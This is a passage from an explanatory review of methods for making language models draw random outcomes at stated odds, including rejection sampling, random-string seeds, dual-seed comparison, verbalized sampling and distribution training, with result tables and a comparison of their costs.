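A(1) = 0.7 / (1.4 × 0.5) = 1

A(0) = 0.3 / (1.4 × 0.5) = 0.43

The model should therefore accept every 1 and 43% of the 0s. Out of 1,000 fair flips, it would keep all 500 or so 1s and about 214 of the 0s, so about 70% of the accepted results would be 1s. After a rejection, the program flips again, so each accepted result takes 1.4 flips on average. With fair flips, no target probability requires more than two flips per accepted result on average.

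The researchers tested 101 target probabilities of a 1, from 0% to 100%, and collected 100 accepted results for each. They added up the total variation distances and averaged the sums over four wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Direct draws | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.81 | 6.08 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.27 | 5.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.30 | 6.66 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.00 | 11.00 |

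For Llama, the average distance per target fell from 0.196 to 0.060. Even a perfect sampler would score a total of about 3 because 100 draws vary by chance, so the method removes most but not all of the bias.

The result seems odd because accepting 43% of the 0s is itself a biased coin flip, which models do badly. Part of the explanation is that the outside coin supplies much of the randomness needed. A model with no randomness, which always gave the likelier outcome when asked for a draw, would have a total error of 25 over the 101 targets. If it instead judged fair flips by a fixed rule, accepting any flip whose correct acceptance chance is at least 50%, its total error would drop to about 14, even though its decisions would be completely predictable. One of Llama's published replies uses this rule to reject a 0. The rule would still fail on the 70:30 coin, because it would reject every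 0.

The outside coin also reduces the effect of the model's errors in judgement. If the model accepted 33% of the 0s instead of 43%, an error of ten points, the share of 1s would be 75% instead of 70%, an error of only five.

The researchers separated the effect of the coin from that of the prompt by always proposing a 1 and measuring how often the model accepted it. They varied the target so that the correct acceptance rate ran from 0 to 1. Without the coin, Llama scored 11.86, so the new prompt accounts for roughly 8 points of its improvement and the outside coin for the other 6. GPT-4.1-nano scored 26.68, worse than its direct draws, so its improvement depended entirely on the coin.

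It is unclear why the prompt helps Llama. The model often left M out of its calculation. When the researchers told it to calculate M properly, its total got worse, rising from 6.08 to 7.36 with the coin and from 11.86 to 18.45 without it.

A program that can flip a fair coin can also draw from the 70:30 distribution directly. The researchers accept that an outside sampler is better where one is available. They compare their work to studying how models do arithmetic without a calculator, and hope to extend it to distributions that someone can describe in words but not as odds. This extension would be more useful than simulating a 70:30 coin, but they haven't tested it.

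### A random string that the model writes

Some fixes need no randomness beyond the ordinary sampling of each token. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a complicated random string and then calculate its choice from that string, using a method the model chooses. One common method adds up the characters' standard numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For the string "k7#Q", the codes are 107, 55, 35 and 81, which add up to 278. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 8. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and those from 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is B. For uneven odds, the models often used a more elaborate formula that also depends on each character's position.

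The string doesn't have to be very random for this to work. Suppose the model wants a fair coin flip and uses only whether the sum is odd or even. If each character's code is odd 80% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of 16 characters is even with a probability of

½ × (1 + 0.6¹⁶) = 0.5001

Combining the small amounts of chance in many characters produces an almost perfectly fair flip. By contrast, Jang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o tried to write a single random number, its answers stayed between 0.23 and 0.65. The weak point is the assumption that the characters are independent. A character that is the same in every string adds nothing, and a model that uses only the first character gets no benefit from the rest.

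Misaki and Akiba tested five models on several choices with stated odds. The table gives total variation distances for a 30:70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others with 8% each. Each figure is the average of ten runs of 100 draws.

| Model | 30:70 coin, plain | 30:70 coin, with string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
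| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

An ordinary random number generator scored 0.040 on the coin and 0.128 on the nine options, so QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which both write long reasoning traces, did about as well as possible. In a separate test, another model's random whole numbers became more evenly spread as researchers let it reason for longer.

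The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. A model that used random strings broke even on average, while the same model told only to vary its moves lost. The programs could see every earlier move but the model couldn't, which probably helped the model in this case because it couldn't try to balance new moves against old ones.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. Later studies have also been less favourable. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found that the method helped open models only if they reliably followed the steps.

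### Two strings instead of one

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,000 strings of 16 characters each, using an alphabet of 95. Every model strongly preferred some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. When Qwen3.5-27B used a string to draw from a distribution, it repeatedly began the string with "K7mP9xQ2".

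Their alternative, dual-seed comparison, has the model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. A position counts as 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code, and 0 otherwise. For example, the characters in "m4Zt" have codes 109, 52, 90 and 116, and those in "B9q!" have codes 66, 57, 113 and 33, so the comparisons give 1, 0, 0, 1. The binary number 1001 is 9, and dividing by 16 gives 0.5625. For the 70:30 choice, this is below 0.7, so the model picks A. The actual method uses 16 characters and divides by 65,536.

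The comparison cancels any preference that the two strings share. If both overuse "#" and "7", each is still equally likely to have the higher character at a given position. But a tie always counts as 0, so

P(1) = (1 − tie rate) / 2

If 10% of the positions were ties, each comparison would give 1 only 45% of the time. The first comparison determines whether the final number is above or below one half, so a "fair" coin based on that number would come out 55:45. Longer strings wouldn't reduce this bias, though they do help when the model adds up all the characters.

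Guo and colleagues drew numbers from five continuous distributions with each method, in five runs of 200 draws. These are the average values of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D for decimals between 0 and 1:

| Model | Direct draws | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
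| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

A perfect sampler would average a D of about 0.06 with 200 draws. Two strings gave the lowest D in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Misaki and Akiba designed theirs mainly for choices among listed options, and Guo and colleagues limited it to 16 characters. But the new method also did better on a task with listed options. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at C 63.9% of the time without a string, 37.6% with one string and 24.7% with two.

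Most of the remaining error comes from the strings the model writes. With a program doing the arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.6 had a D of 0.342 before it shuffled its strings and 0.137 afterwards. When a program also wrote the strings, D fell to 0.055. The two strings a model writes in one reply are evidently not independent, since the second can depend on the first.

MiniMax-M2.5 made at least one arithmetic mistake in the comparisons more than three-quarters of the time, yet its final numbers were usually about as well distributed as they would have been with correct arithmetic from that point on. A wrong calculation can still spread the answers out. But a user who checked the model's working to verify a particular draw would often find errors.

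### Listing the odds and letting a program draw

Verbalized sampling relies on models being better at describing distributions than at drawing from them. The model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and a program picks one according to those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. For the 70:30 choice, the model would write "A: 0.7, B: 0.3", and a random number generator would choose between A and B with those probabilities. Jang and colleagues scored GPT-4o's stated probabilities in essentially this way and found them far closer to the targets than the model's own draws.

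This works only if the program makes the final draw. The prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) instead tells the model to choose the listed responses at random from the full distribution, so the model makes the draw. Other researchers keep the whole list as their sample, which is reasonable for collecting varied story ideas. But a list with one A and one B is a 50:50 sample, whatever probabilities are listed beside them.

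The model also has to be able to list sensible outcomes and probabilities. Arabi and colleagues tried the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With the published prompt, every listed probability was zero for 46 of 100 targets, and for another 14 the list contained only impossible outcomes. At best, the method lowered the model's excess total variation distance by 12%, to 0.518. Studies of much larger models report bigger gains.

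Open-ended requests have too many possible answers to list, and making responses more varied may lower their quality. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling produced more varied responses on creative tasks, but an automatic judge rated GPT-5.4's responses at 85.2, compared with 89.7 for direct requests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better overall than simply asking for all the answers, so the probabilities may add little when the aim is variety rather than particular odds.

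### Training on the right mix of answers

The remaining option is to correct the token probabilities themselves. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean. They compared two kinds of training target.

With hard targets, a program draws answers from the correct distribution, and the model learns to reproduce them. For a 70:30 coin, about 70% of the training examples have one answer and 30% have the other. With soft targets, the model learns the probabilities directly. If an answer takes several tokens, a program calculates the correct probabilities for each token. Suppose the possible answers are 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.5. After a 1, the next digit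 should be 2 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6.

The training covered 24 types of distribution, and the tests included 12 others, such as a curve with four peaks. The error typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its previous value, both on the new types and on new settings of the old ones. The two kinds of target worked about equally well, though hard targets took roughly ten times as many training steps. The models also improved on reworded requests, so they hadn't just learned to respond to one sentence.

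The success of hard targets fits the explanation that collapse comes partly from training on single answers. Hard-target training works much like the ordinary training on example answers that made OLMo-2 a worse sampler. The important difference seems to be that hard-target examples include a whole distribution of answers to each request.

Some of the improvement carried over to requests that name no distribution, such as "tell me a random city". The researchers sent 102 such requests 100 times each and counted the different answers. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers rose from 5.8% to 40.1% for Gemma 3 27B and from 10.9% to 49.1% for Qwen3-14B. It rose for nine of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen and both Llama models. More variety doesn't prove that a model has the right odds, because nobody has specified how often each answer should appear.

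After soft-target training, GPT-OSS-20B wrote multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread much more evenly over A, B, C and D, but far fewer of its replies were usable questions.

Training also weakened some models' other abilities. On a set of five short general tests, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.682 to 0.719. The clearest drop was in school-level arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have taught the models to reason less. The models lost little or none of their ability to predict ordinary text, so the training hadn't simply made the probabilities more even in every prediction.

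Arabi and colleagues instead trained their small model to sample from the distributions it states. Its excess distance fell to 0.376, a much larger improvement than verbalized sampling gave the same model. The samples can only be as accurate as the stated distribution, so a model that states unequal odds for a fair die will learn to roll it with those odds.

### Cost, independence and what each repair corrects

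Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when the odds are known, an outside random number generator needs less computation, is more accurate and is easier to check than any of the other methods. The others are worth considering when no tool is available or when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

| Repair | Source of chance | Cost per draw | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
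| Random-number tool | Program | One tool call | Fixed or missing seed |
| Supplied random number | Program | Some reasoning | Difficult conversions |
| Rejection sampling | Program and token draws | Up to two reasoned replies on average | Biased acceptance |
| One or two random strings | Token draws | A long reply | Repeated characters, ties, poor arithmetic |
| Verbalized sampling | Program | A list of answers | Wrong or incomplete list |
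| Training | Token draws | A short reply, after the cost of training | Lost abilities, unfamiliar requests |

The total computation depends on how many draws are needed. A single verbalized list can supply thousands of draws from the same distribution, while the string methods need a new string for each draw. Training takes a lot of computation up front but doesn't make replies longer.

All of these methods can give independent draws in separate requests, but only if each request gets fresh randomness. At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt should write the same string and reach the same answer every time. Showing it the earlier strings would produce new ones, but each draw would then depend on the previous draws. A generator that restarts from the same seed for each request also repeats its output, even though each number looks random.

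An even split isn't enough if somebody has a reason to predict or influence the result. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for passwords, security keys or anything with money directly at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings. For a prize draw, an outside random number generator that records its seeds would be much easier to defend.

Most of these repairs correct only the answer frequency, one of the four readings of a model's probabilities. If the model settles the outcome before answering, whether with a random string or other reasoning, the token probability just before the final answer should still be close to 1. Only training changes the token probabilities for a direct request. Verbalized sampling relies on the stated probability, so any error in it carries over to the results.

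None of these methods is designed to correct a model's stated confidence. A model that uses a random string to guess heads half the time could still claim to be 90% sure of each guess. Aggarwal's training on unpredictable questions comes closer to addressing that problem, but it made the model's stated confidence on answerable questions worse.
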